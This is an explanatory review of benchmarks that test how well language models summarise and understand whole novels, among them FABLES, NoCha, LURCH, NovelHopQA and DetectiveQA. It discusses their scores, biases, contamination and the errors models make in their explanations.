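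Language models produced many of the errors in this test by rewriting accurate human summaries, and these artificial errors may be easier to spot than natural mistakes. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 48% at the longest length before training on the dataset's own examples and 76% afterwards, slightly ahead of GPT-5.2. The gain may reflect more careful reading of novels, familiarity with planted errors, or both. The scores are also imprecise because there are only 100 summaries at this length. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 65% to 82%.

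### How can a summary be 90% faithful and still mislead?

Suppose a summary of *The Tainted Cup* makes ten claims. Nine are true, including that Blas dies of dappleglass, that Din finds a reagents key in Aristan's chest, that Nusis cannot identify which portal it opens, and that someone murders her for the key. The tenth claim, that the key opens a gate the killer needs to get through, is false. This summary is 90% faithful, but anyone relying on it would misunderstand the whole plot.

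Deleting the tenth claim would make the summary 100% faithful. The summary would then give readers no false beliefs about the vial, but they still wouldn't know why anyone wanted it. Faithfulness weights every claim equally and doesn't measure what is missing. It also scores claims separately, so a summary can lose points for a wrong name but not for telling true events in a confusing order.

The readers' general comments on the FABLES summaries suggest that these problems were common. Readers complained of omissions in 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and in 65% to 85% of the other models'. Depending on the model, a third to two thirds of summaries left out key events. Readers also found problems with chronology in a third of Claude's summaries and 62% of Mixtral's.

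The summaries averaged about 600 tokens, or half of one percent of the book, so they had to omit nearly everything, and readers will disagree about what they should include. But some of the choices were plainly bad. Every model except Claude 3 Opus sometimes treated the acknowledgements and author biographies at the end of a book as part of the story. One summary of a book that isn't set in the modern world emphasized themes of the digital age, apparently because the last pages listed the author's social media accounts.

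#### Too much attention to the ending

Kim and colleagues also noticed that the two models given the largest chunks of text tended to overemphasise the ends of books and neglect the beginnings. This affected at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries (about five) and 7.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's (about two). These numbers are small, but Claude 2 had done something similar with *A History of Burning*.

The heroine of *Divine Rivals*, Iris, is a young journalist who becomes a war correspondent to look for her missing brother. Of the 22 claims extracted from Claude 3 Opus's summary of the novel, ten are about a battle late in the book and its aftermath, and one is about her rivalry with Roman Kitt at the newspaper, which gives the novel its title.

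Other evidence suggests that models lose details from the middle of a book. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, gave models from 2024 the full text of 16 novels, most of them published in 2025. Each question was about one passage of roughly 4,000 tokens, and the models answered with a short summary. GPT-4o had already listed the passage's facts at three levels, from its main theme down to fine details.

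On questions about the plot, the models' answers included 77% to 95% of the main themes but only 15% to 38% of the details. The share of details included was up to 10 percentage points lower for passages between 20% and 80% of the way through the book than for passages near either end.

Deng and colleagues' automatic checker also rated only 45% to 64% of the sentences in the answers as faithful. I would not compare these percentages with the much higher ones given earlier for whole-book summaries, because the checker compared each answer only with the passage behind the question. It may have marked a sentence as unfaithful when the supporting evidence was in another chapter.

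### Which chapters do summaries cover?

Complaints about emphasis are hard to interpret without knowing how people would have summarised the same books. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared models' summaries of 150 novels with the plot summaries on Wikipedia. The novels, which range from *Candide* to *The Maltese Falcon*, are all out of copyright in the United States and average 147,000 tokens and 32 chapters.

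Nine models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarised every novel under four conditions, producing 5,400 summaries. They received either the full text or only the title and author, with or without Wikipedia's guidelines for plot summaries.

Hicke and colleagues then used GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, to match each sentence of each summary to the chapters in which its events happen. The model was given the summary and one chapter at a time, so it never had to handle a whole novel. On four novels that two experts had matched by hand, it reached an F1 of 80. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 88 but would have cost much more. The matches therefore contain a fair number of errors, but these should affect the human and model summaries about equally.

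Each match has a position between 0 and 1. In a 40-chapter novel, for example, a sentence about chapter 30 has a position of 0.75. An average above 0.5 means the summary leans towards the second half of the book.

| Summaries | Average position | Chapters left out | Sentences matching no chapter | Agreement with the book's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.54 | 22% | 9% | 0.70 |
| Models, full text | 0.57 | 27% | 5% | 0.62 |
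| Models, full text and guidelines | 0.56 | 27% | 7% | 0.63 |
| Models, title only | 0.53 | 42% | 23% | 0.50 |

The last column uses Kendall's tau, where 1 means that a summary follows chapter order exactly. Each model row is an average across all nine models, and the larger models did better on coverage. Across the four conditions, GPT-5.4 left out 17% of chapters, fewer than Wikipedia's editors did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro left out 24%.

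The emphasis on endings, by contrast, tended to increase with model size. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average position of 0.57 across the four conditions. The difference between 0.57 and 0.54 is only about one chapter in a novel of 32 chapters, but the extra weight is concentrated at the very end. Wikipedia's summaries cover novels fairly evenly, with slight rises at the beginning, middle and end, while GPT-5.4's have a clear spike in the final segment.

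#### Reading or remembering?

The models had almost certainly seen novels this old in training, and the title-only condition gives an idea of how much they can produce from memory alone. Given only the title, they left out far more chapters than they did with the full text, and nearly a quarter of their sentences matched nothing in the book. Some of these sentences were invented, particularly by the smaller models. Having the text clearly helped, so the full-text summaries did not come from memory alone.

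The emphasis on endings appeared mainly when the models had the text. When they worked from memory, their average position was 0.53, close to Wikipedia's 0.54. This may be because a model's memory of a classic comes partly from summaries and essays by people, so its own summaries have a similar balance.

*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) also compared summaries written from memory with summaries written from the full text. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote five of both kinds for each of 25 classics, and the same two models judged which were more complete. On average, the summaries written from the full text were judged more complete. But those written from memory often came out ahead for *Ulysses*, and for some combinations of writer and judge they did so by a wide margin for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which is nearly half a million words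 long.

A person would be unlikely to summarise a book better from memory than with the book open. Part of the explanation for this result is that some of Gemini's summaries of *The Divine Comedy* went through the poem section by section and stopped before the end. The judges also looked for completeness, not accuracy, so an invented episode could have counted in a summary's favour. Even so, the result suggests that contamination can contribute a lot to summaries of famous novels.

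#### Attention inside one model

As a language model writes each token, a mechanism called attention gives different weights to the earlier tokens in its context window. These weights affect how much each earlier token influences what comes next. Hicke and colleagues measured attention in Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, as it summarised four novels. For each sentence of a summary, they calculated the share of attention that went to each chapter.

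In 63% of cases, the chapter that received the most attention was one the sentence described. The figure was much lower for long novels. For *Carmilla*, a novella with 17 short chapters, it was 86% without Wikipedia's guidelines and 95% with them. For *Rookwood*, which has 51 chapters, it was 25% without the guidelines and 33% with them.

Hicke and colleagues suggest that the model attends less reliably to the right chapter in a longer text, and that this may contribute to poor summaries. That is plausible, but the evidence is limited to one small model and four books, and averaging attention across many parts of a network can hide what any one part is doing. A long chapter may also receive more attention because it contains more tokens. The figures don't show whether misdirected attention causes the emphasis on endings. That emphasis was at least as strong in much larger models, whose attention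 nobody outside the companies can inspect.

### Is Wikipedia the right standard?

One objection is that Wikipedia's even coverage is an editorial convention. Several people usually work on each summary, perhaps with the book open, and they are writing for an encyclopaedia. Someone who understood a novel might still skip half of the middle and spend a long time on the ending when describing it to a friend. Endings also resolve what came before, so a summary of a detective novel would be poor if it skimped on the solution.

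If the models didn't know the convention, Wikipedia's guidelines should have helped, but they moved the average position only from 0.57 to 0.56. This counts somewhat against the objection, although general advice on writing a plot summary may not cover how much space to give each chapter. The complaints in FABLES are better evidence, because those readers weren't comparing against a Wikipedia summary and still thought that some summaries neglected the beginning.

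Models do not favour endings in every kind of text. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that models' summaries of product reviews and news interviews were slightly closer in content to the beginning of the source than to the middle or end. The difference could be due to length, since these texts are much shorter than novels. Models may also have learned that important information tends to come first in news and last in novels. If so, their emphasis on the endings of novels would reflect a judgement, perhaps an exaggerated one, about what matters in a story more than a failure to take in the earlier chapters.

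Balanced coverage doesn't prove understanding either. A model could write one accurate sentence about each chapter of *The Tainted Cup* and never connect the vial in the chest with the cure. Matching a sentence to a chapter also doesn't establish that every detail in the sentence is right. Hicke and colleagues show that GPT-5.4's summaries cover more of a novel's chapters than Wikipedia's do, but they did not have readers check each claim, so the summaries could be more or less faithful than the 91% that Claude 3 Opus scored in 2024.

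## Can models tell true claims about a new novel from false ones?

A model that summarises a book can leave out anything it hasn't understood. In NoCha, people who have read the book choose claims about it, and the model has to label each one true or false.

The best model tested in mid-2024, GPT-4o, judged both claims correctly in 56% of the pairs it attempted. Guessing would get 25%, and human readers seem to get about 95% or more.

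### How readers wrote the claims

Karpinska and colleagues collected 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books. Sixty-three of the books were published in 2023 or 2024, and the other four are classics such as *Little Women*. They hired 18 readers through Upwork, and five volunteers, including three of the researchers, also took part.

For each pair, a reader wrote a true claim and a false one about the same event or character, differing only in the false information. Readers were asked to include some truth in the false claims and to avoid simply swapping in a random name. In one example, the false claim is that Martha marries an art broker despite her romantic ties with a man called Patrick. She does marry the art broker, but she only becomes involved with Patrick afterwards.

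The claims average 18 words. Readers wrote six to ten pairs an hour and found it much harder to think of good ones after the first 10 or 15 for a book. In about 30% of pairs, a language model had written one claim and a reader added the other. Two of the researchers then reviewed every pair, which took each about 160 hours.

The guidelines also asked for claims that would be tricky for a model, so the scores don't measure how often a model would be wrong about an ordinary question on a novel. *CLIPPER* (2025), which had models generate claims from outlines of books, found its claims easier than NoCha's, probably because human readers write claims about details that an outline leaves out.

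In the test, a model receives the entire book and one claim. It is told to explain its decision in a paragraph, then answer "true" only if the whole claim is true. It never sees the two claims together, so it can't compare them to work out which one the reader altered.

### Pair accuracy

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model labels both claims correctly. A model that called every claim true would label half the claims correctly but score zero on pairs. A model that guessed at random on each claim would get both right a quarter of the time.

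GPT-4o correctly labelled 77.5% of the true claims and 75.9% of the false ones. If its errors on the two claims in a pair were independent, it would get both right in 0.775 × 0.759 = 58.8% of pairs. It actually got both right in 55.8% of pairs (344 of 617).

GPT-4o labelled 478 true claims and 468 false claims correctly, a small difference. It labelled both claims correctly in 344 pairs, so it must have called both true in 134 pairs and both false in 124. It got both wrong in only 15 pairs.

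GPT-4o usually failed by giving both claims in a pair the same answer, which suggests that it either missed the difference between them or rejected both because of something they had in common. It accepted the false claim and rejected the true one in only 15 pairs. We would expect more such pairs if it had often drawn definite but wrong conclusions about the plot. For example, a model that wrongly inferred that Nusis identified the portal should accept the false claim about her and reject the true one.

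The same pattern appears in all six closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private). The last column below is calculated from the published counts.

| Model (2024) | Pairs attempted | True claims right | False claims right | Both right | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 617 | 77.5% | 75.9% | 55.8% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 937 | 82.2% | 64.7% | 49.4% | 48% |
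| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 514 | 59.7% | 83.7% | 48.1% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 937 | 55.3% | 83.5% | 41.0% | 57% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 617 | 57.2% | 78.8% | 40.2% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 515 | 51.7% | 78.1% | 34.2% | 61% |

Four of the six models answered "false" much too often, while Claude 3 Opus leaned towards "true". Some of this may depend on how much proof a model requires. One true claim about Nora Roberts's *Inheritance* describes a ghost called Clover as benevolent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected it because the text never states this outright, although Clover plays music to cheer up the heroine and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. The instruction to answer "false" if any part of a claim is false probably encourages this strictness.

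Label bias also helps to explain why all five open-weight models scored below 25%, the score expected from random guessing on pairs. The best of them, Command R, got 22.5% of pairs right with a simplified prompt, but it labelled 59% of single claims correctly, so it had some ability to tell true from false. It scored below chance on pairs because it called most claims true.

Researchers have since used pair accuracy outside fiction. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a contest on scientific claims. The contest alters the evidence instead of the claim, so each system receives a claim once with the original table or figure and once with a slightly altered copy. The system gets credit only if it accepts the claim with the original and rejects it with the altered copy.

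### How do people compare?

Karpinska and colleagues report 97.4% human accuracy on individual claims. They had new readers of six of the books label 152 claims, and 148 of the labels matched the originals. The comparable figure for GPT-4o is 76.7%, the average of its scores on true and false claims, rather than its pair accuracy.

People got 74 of 76 pairs right (97%) if the four disagreements make up two whole pairs, or 72 (95%) if each is in a different pair. The paper gives the second count but describes only two disputed pairs. Either way, GPT-4o scored about 40 percentage points lower.

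One disputed pair concerned whether a couple had been engaged for two years or three, a detail the book mentions once. The other, about *The Great Gatsby*, was a mistake in the test because the original reader had confused the book with the film. The human score is a rough estimate, since only one new reader was tested on each of six books, but the choice of readers is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

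### Two failed pairs

One of the failures Karpinska and colleagues print involves the pair of claims about whether Nusis can identify the portal in *The Tainted Cup*. Both claims also say that the reagents key came from Rona Aristan's wooden chest.

The model labelled the true claim "false" on the grounds that the key given to Nusis had not come from the chest. It also labelled the false claim "false", this time correctly, but its reasoning did not include that objection. If the test had used only the false claim, the model would have seemed to understand the episode.

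The model apparently failed to connect the key that Nusis studies with the key that Din found earlier. That connection requires only two scenes, and the mistake doesn't involve the twist about the cure.

In the other example, the model gave contradictory accounts of the same text. Ernest, the narrator of Benjamin Stevenson's mystery *Everyone on This Train Is a Suspect*, hints early on at how the first victim will die. The model cited these hints when it judged the true claim, but wrote that there were none when it judged the false one. It had the whole novel in its context window both times.

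### Did models do worse when a claim needed the whole book?

Karpinska and colleagues had four readers label 121 of the pairs, from eight books, by how much text a person would need to judge them. The label "passage" meant up to three or four paragraphs. If the two claims in a pair needed different amounts of text, the pair got the label for the larger amount. The results below are for the six closed models combined.

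| Evidence needed | Pairs | Attempts by the six models | Both claims right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 15 | 82 | 59.8% |
| A passage | 48 | 212 | 47.6% |
| Scattered parts of the book | 58 | 250 | 41.6% |

One claim of the last kind, about Kristen Perrin's *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, is that Emily Sparrow, who disappeared in 1966, was pregnant with John's child. The chapters set in 1966 leave two men as possible fathers. Much later, in the present day, John tells the heroine, Annie, that he is her grandfather. Annie's mother was Emily's baby, so John was the father. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected the claim on the grounds that either man could be the father, as a reader who had stopped partway through might.

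The scores fall in the order we would expect if global comprehension is harder, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because there are only 15 sentence-level pairs and one model raises their average considerably. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 12 of the 13 pairs it attempted, while the other five models together were right on 54%.

In the paper's statistical analysis, which allows for some pairs being harder than others, pairs that needed the whole book were harder than those that needed a sentence or two (p = 0.03), but not detectably different from those that needed a passage (p = 0.96). If we combine the sentence and passage pairs, the models got 51% of them right, compared with 42% of the whole-book pairs, a modest gap in the expected direction.

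The low score on sentence-level pairs is perhaps more surprising. An earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo found the planted sentence every time in a needle-in-a-haystack test of 128,000 tokens, but GPT-4 Turbo got only 6 of 13 sentence-level pairs right. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which requires a model to judge both claims in a pair correctly. If its errors are independent, a model with 77% accuracy on single claims gets only about 60% of pairs right. But the task was also harder, because the model had to find a sentence that belongs to the story and decide whether it settles a claim, rather than find one that stands out.

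### Fantasy was harder than realistic fiction

The six closed models had a pair accuracy of 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on speculative fiction, which includes fantasy, science fiction and ghost stories. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can rely more on general knowledge when a story is set in a realistic world. For example, a model's training covers ordinary door keys, but a key in *The Tainted Cup* can be a vial of reagents, which the model has to learn from the book.

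The difference between contemporary and speculative fiction is statistically significant, with several hundred pairs of each. The speculative books are longer, averaging 148,000 tokens against 115,000, but length probably isn't the main reason for the difference, because no model's accuracy, among the six tested, correlated significantly with book length.

The high score on historical fiction is less reliable because it comes from only 67 pairs. Judging by the published counts and lengths, these cover five books, including *The Great Gatsby*, *Anne of Green Gables* and *Little Women*, which will all have been in the models' training data. However, GPT-4o also did well on the newer historical books, getting 15 of 22 pairs right.

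Contamination doesn't seem to have raised the scores much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on the classics (23%) than on the new books (42%), and the models as a group did no better on books from 2023 than on those from 2024, which were less likely to be in their training data. Removing the classics lowers GPT-4o's overall score by only half a point.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

Pair accuracy makes lucky answers less likely, but it doesn't rule them out. Three of the researchers checked 293 explanations that models gave for correct answers about books the researchers had read. They found mistakes in 95, nearly a third.

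| Model (2024) | Explanations checked | Share with mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 77 | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 21.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46 | 28.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60 | 45.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41 | 65.9% |

One of these explanations concerns *Everyone on This Train Is a Suspect*. GPT-4o correctly rejected the claim that hints about the first victim's death appear only in chapter 11. It cited a bloodied handprint and a dripping murder weapon from the prologue as evidence. But in that passage Ernest, a mystery writer, is listing things that usually appear in a mystery's prologue. The victim dies of poison, and the real hint is a remark that the idea for the book came from a drink with him.

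GPT-4o's explanation for another correct answer, about Laura McHugh's *Safe and Sound*, includes a quotation in which a man chokes the heroine. The line isn't in the novel, and he never chokes her.

A mistake in a model's explanation doesn't always mean that its answer was a guess. Claude 3 Opus accepted a true claim about two characters in John Brownlow's *Assassin Eighteen* who had the same dream while underwater, and it quoted the line that proves the claim. Its explanation was wrong only about who had rescued them, because it mixed in a rescue from much later in the book.

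We also can't assume that the explanation led to the answer. The prompt asked for the explanation first, but 68% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations contained "true" or "false" in their opening sentence, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. When a model states its verdict first, the rest of the explanation may be a justification of that verdict.

### Adding irrelevant stories

A model can struggle with a novel because the relevant parts are far apart or because a lot of other text surrounds them. Karpinska and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the surrounding text by using three collections of short stories and one of essays. Each claim concerned a single piece, and the models judged it once with only that piece (about 8,500 tokens on average) and once with the whole collection (80,000 to 129,000 tokens).

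| Model (2024) | Pairs | Whole collection | Relevant piece only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51 | 57% | 71% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 51 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69 | 38% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 39% | 51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43 | 53% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44 | 41% | 41% |

Four of the models did much worse when given the whole collection, although the evidence for each claim was the same and the other pieces were irrelevant to it. Claude 3 Opus scored 26 points lower. The two Gemini models' scores barely changed.

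If irrelevant text alone can lower a model's score by 26 points, then some of the errors on novels may come from distraction rather than from a failure to connect distant scenes. The extra text in a novel is more relevant, since it involves the same characters and places. It might help a model by giving context, or it might be even more distracting because it resembles the evidence.

The right-hand column also shows that the length of the texts was only part of the problem. Even with a single piece, which a person could read in about half an hour, the best model failed on 29% of pairs.

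### Giving the model only excerpts

Karpinska and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with retrieval. A keyword search ranked excerpts of about 285 words by how well they matched each claim, and the model judged the claim from the top 5, 25 or 50. On average, 50 excerpts made up 17% of a book.

With 50 excerpts, GPT-4o got 49.7% of all 1,001 pairs right. No other model scored as high with the whole book, although the others attempted fewer pairs. On the pairs that all six closed models attempted, GPT-4o scored 51% with 50 excerpts and 58% with the whole book.

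| What GPT-4o received | One or two sentences needed | A passage needed | Scattered parts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 excerpts | 47% | 23% | 26% |
| 25 excerpts | 67% | 44% | 29% |
| 50 excerpts | 73% | 46% | 41% |
| The whole book | 62% | 65% | 48% |

The excerpts worked best for claims that depend on a sentence or two. They may even have done better than the whole book on these claims (11 of 15 pairs against 8 of 13), but the difference could easily be chance. The last row covers fewer pairs than the others because the longest books didn't fit in GPT-4o's context window.

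The search gave GPT-4o the excerpts in order of relevance rather than story order, which presumably made it harder to follow a sequence of events. Even so, GPT-4o scored only about six points higher with the whole book than with the excerpts on claims whose evidence is scattered. The search may have found most of that evidence, or GPT-4o may have made poor use of the rest of the book.

Given only five excerpts, GPT-4o labelled 90% of false claims correctly but just 34% of true ones. It seems to have answered "false" when it lacked evidence. It would have scored very well on a test made up mostly of false claims, but its pair accuracy was 28%, barely above guessing.

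### Unequal sets of books

The models' results cover different sets of claims. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo could process only 617 pairs because the longer books exceeded their context windows. The two Gemini models could fit every book in theirs but returned "prohibited content" errors for almost half of the claims, probably because of copyright.

Only 354 pairs got an answer from all six closed models. The models ranked in the same order on these pairs, with GPT-4o first at 58.2% and Claude 3 Opus second at 50.8%, so the unequal sets don't seem to have distorted the main comparison much. GPT-4o's lead there was statistically significant over the other four models but not over Claude 3 Opus.

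The books are also unrepresentative of fiction as a whole. All are in English, and many are romance, mystery or fantasy because readers chose what to read. Experimental novels would be hard to use because every claim has to be indisputably true or false, and even careful readers disagree about what happens in them.

### Later results

The newest model in the 2024 paper is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Karpinska and colleagues ran on 22 June 2024. They promised to keep testing new models and adding books. In November 2024, according to NoCha's *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, they added 164 pairs about 13 more books, for a total of 1,165 pairs about 80 books. They ran the new claims only on models that had done better than guessing on the original set. If several versions of a model qualified, they used only the latest.

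That expansion is the last dated update on the page. The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy and how many pairs it attempted, but not when it was tested. This makes it a poor guide to how scores have changed over time, especially since the models did not all attempt the same books.

The paper's results predate reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering and first became available in September 2024. The original test limited a model's whole response to 800 tokens. In a pilot with 176 pairs, asking for a short explanation before the answer barely changed the scores. Claude 3 Opus scored 39.8% with or without an explanation, and GPT-4o scored 50% with one and 49.4% without. A model that spends thousands of tokens checking a claim against different chapters might do much better, but these results don't show whether it would.

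Scores on other long-text tests suggest that the 2024 figures are badly out of date. The best model in late 2026 scores 88.7% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, which requires models to combine information from documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. But these documents aren't novels, and most are shorter than the average book in NoCha.

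## What makes a question about a whole novel hard for a model?

A question about a whole novel tends to differ from a question about one scene in several ways at once. The text is longer, the model needs more of it to answer, the relevant passages are further apart, and the model may have to work out one thing before it can work out the next. NoCha's readers sorted claims only by how much text a person would need to judge them, so its results don't show which of these differences causes the errors.

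Tests that measure the four factors separately suggest that each makes questions somewhat harder, but what a question asks for often matters more. Models tested in 2025 missed contradictions in stories about three pages long, so length alone can't explain the difficulty.

### Scope, dispersion and depth

In 2024, Goldman and colleagues sorted long-text tests by judging for themselves how much information a question needs and how hard that information is to find. In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) replaced these judgements with quantities that a program can calculate, and added a measure of reasoning steps. They applied all three measures to LURCH, an October 2026 set of 6,550 questions about long texts.

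Suppose a text is *L* tokens long and the passages needed to answer a question add up to *S* tokens. Evidence scope is the share of the text that these passages take up:

scope = *S* / *L*

Evidence dispersion is a measure of how widely they are spread. If *H* is the distance in tokens from the start of the first passage to the end of the last, then

dispersion = (*H* − *S*) / (*L* − *S*)

Dispersion is the amount of irrelevant text between the first and last passages of evidence, divided by the total amount of irrelevant text. It is 0 when the evidence is one continuous passage, and 1 when the evidence starts with the first token of the text and ends with the last.

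For example, answering a question about a 100,000-token book might require three passages of 200 tokens each. The first starts at token 5,000 and the last ends at token 94,999.

- *S* is 600, so the scope is 600 / 100,000, or 0.6%.
- *H* is 94,999 − 5,000 + 1, or 90,000.
- The dispersion is (90,000 − 600) / (100,000 − 600), or about 0.90.

If the same three passages all fell within a 3,000-token chapter, the scope would still be 0.6% but the dispersion would be only 0.02.

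Dispersion depends only on where the evidence begins and ends. In the example, moving the middle passage anywhere between the other two would not change the dispersion. Two short passages at opposite ends of a novel have about the same dispersion as fifty spread evenly through it, although their scope differs.

Reasoning depth is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step depends on the one before. Reading a fact from the text counts as one step. Qin and colleagues give the example of asking which film came out first, *Bichunmoo* or *Musa*. The model has to read both release years and then compare them. Neither reading depends on the other, so the depth is two, and it would still be two for ten films.

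A question can have widely dispersed evidence but little depth. To check NoCha's claim about Emily Sparrow's baby, a reader has to learn that John is Annie's grandfather and that Annie's mother was the baby, then combine the two facts. The evidence is chapters apart, but the depth is only about two. Depth also doesn't account for how difficult each step is, so comparing two dates counts the same as guessing a murderer's motive.

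### How much does each property matter?

Qin and colleagues started with 323,040 questions from 26 existing sources and kept those about real English texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They dropped any question that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly without the text. If a source had not marked the evidence for its answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro selected passages, and they kept the question only if another model answered it correctly all three times from those passages alone. Gemini 3.7 Flash then listed the steps from the evidence to the answer, which determined the question's depth.

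The worked example above is close to a typical LURCH question in length and scope. The median text has 103,000 tokens, and the median scope is 0.66%. In 11% of questions, all the evidence is in one block, and the other questions have a median dispersion of 0.39.

GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B each answered every question three times with the full text. Qin and colleagues then estimated how the score changes with each property, holding the other properties, the model and the source of the question constant. In the table, "low" and "high" are the 25th and 75th percentiles among questions from the same source.

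| Property | Change in score from low to high (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Length of text | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Evidence scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 |

All four have small effects. Moving from low to high length lowers performance by 2.0 points when the evidence is dispersed and by 1.1 points when it is clustered. The difference between these drops is statistically significant but less than one point. The paper's abstract makes it sound larger, stating that performance "degrades sharply" in longer texts when the evidence is dispersed but stays "relatively stable" when it is localised.

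The gaps are larger when several properties are high together. The models averaged 88% on questions that were at or below their source's median for scope, dispersion and depth. They averaged 76% on 164 questions that were above the median on all three but in the top tenth on none. Some of that gap exists because some sources are harder than others, and it shrinks to about eight points when scores are compared with the average for the same source and model.

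Qin and colleagues conclude that moderately high values on all three properties make a question harder than an extreme value on one. Scores were 5.4 points below average for the first kind of question and 2.8 points below for the second, but the confidence intervals overlap a lot.

Scope, dispersion and depth also add little to predictions of how well a model will do. Knowing which source a question came from reduced prediction error by 4.5%. Adding the three properties to a prediction that already used the source, the model and the length reduced the error by a further 0.6%. Something else about the questions evidently accounts for most of the variation.

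The true effects could be larger, for three reasons. The estimates compare questions within one source, so they don't cover the full difference between asking about one scene and about a whole novel. The depth figures are also noisy. When GPT-5.6 Terra listed the steps for the same questions, it arrived at the same depth only 66% of the time, and such errors usually make a relationship look weaker than it is. Requiring questions to be answerable by a model from selected passages may also have removed some of the most global ones, such as those about a book's themes.

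However, these are associations, so questions that need more evidence may be harder for other reasons. Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better on questions with a larger scope, while the other three models did worse.

LURCH's main limitation for our purposes is that it contains few questions about novels. Only 249 of its 6,550 questions (4%) are about novels, in two sets taken from *∞Bench* (2024), the test that renames the main characters of well-known books. About 77% concern financial documents, Wikipedia articles or scientific papers. The relevant passages in a financial report may be spread out but have little to do with each other, whereas a late chapter of a novel can change what an early one means.

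### More steps or more places to look?

*NovelHopQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used only novels and varied both the number of steps needed to answer a question and the length of the text. Its 4,000 questions are about excerpts of 64,000, 96,000 or 128,000 tokens from 83 books on Project Gutenberg.

GPT-4o first wrote a question about a single paragraph that mentioned an important character, place or object. A program then found another paragraph that mentioned the same thing along with a new keyword, and GPT-4o rewrote the question so that answering it required both paragraphs. Repeating this produced questions that required up to four paragraphs. Student checkers judged that about 95% of the questions they saw required the intended number of steps.

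The table gives the average accuracy of seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o1 and GPT-4o.

| Length of excerpt (tokens) | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 86.4% | 79.5% | 77.1% | 73.8% |
| 96,000 | 83.5% | 76.5% | 74.7% | 71.9% |
| 128,000 | 81.7% | 73.5% | 72.0% | 68.9% |

Scores fall by about 12 points when a question takes four steps instead of one, whatever the length of the text, and by around five points when the text doubles in length. The strongest models followed the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 92% on one-step questions at 64,000 tokens and 79% on four-step questions at 128,000.

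Extra reasoning steps added little difficulty once the models had the right paragraphs. Gupta and colleagues also tested the models with only the paragraphs that a question was based on, and average accuracy was 94.2% for questions that took one step and 93.2% for those that took four. This counts against the explanation that models have trouble reasoning through several steps.

Gupta and colleagues then kept only the questions that all seven models had answered correctly from the relevant paragraphs alone, so the models' errors on the long excerpts must come mostly from the surrounding text. In LURCH's terms, a four-step question also has a larger scope than a one-step question and probably a larger dispersion. More than half of the drop comes with the second step, when a model first has to find two paragraphs instead of one.

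The keywords guarantee only that the paragraphs mention the same things, not that events in one cause or explain events in another. Answering a four-step question here may therefore be more like collecting four facts about a character than working out what was in Aristan's vial. GPT-4.1 also marked the answers, and it may miss some of the same things as GPT-4o.

#### Following a detective's reasoning

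Questions about detective novels involve longer chains of reasoning. *DetectiveQA* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,200 multiple-choice questions about English and Chinese mysteries in which readers get the same evidence as the detective. The model receives the novel up to the point where the answer appears, an average of 118,000 tokens. Each question comes with a list of the facts and inferences that lead to the answer, with an average of 8.5 per question.

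One question is about why a woman called Sainsbury Seale has disappeared. The correct option is that she "met an untimely end". The reasoning is that she left her luggage behind, so she probably didn't mean to leave, and that she had arranged to spend the evening with a friend, so she should have been back at her hotel by then.

That example has five listed steps, but the two facts come from paragraphs 734 and 740, so a reader could work out the answer from about a page of the book. The detective's answer comes much later, in paragraph 1202. A long chain of reasoning doesn't necessarily require global comprehension, and Xu and colleagues don't report how many of their questions have evidence this close together.

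GPT-4 compared each model's explanation with the list and counted how many steps it included.

| Model (2024) | Right answers, given the novel | Listed steps included, given the novel | Right answers, given only title and author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 82% | 37% | 23% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 27% | 43% |
| KimiChat | 64% | 28% | 45% |
| o1-mini | 61% | 24% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 21% | 39% |

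Claude 3 Opus chose the right option four times out of five, but its explanations included little more than a third of the steps. Some of the answers may have been guesses or memories of famous mysteries, since even without seeing the book, most of the models scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. But the low percentages don't show that the models missed the steps they left out. A person explaining why Sainsbury Seale is probably dead might mention only the luggage, and Xu and colleagues didn't score human explanations for comparison.

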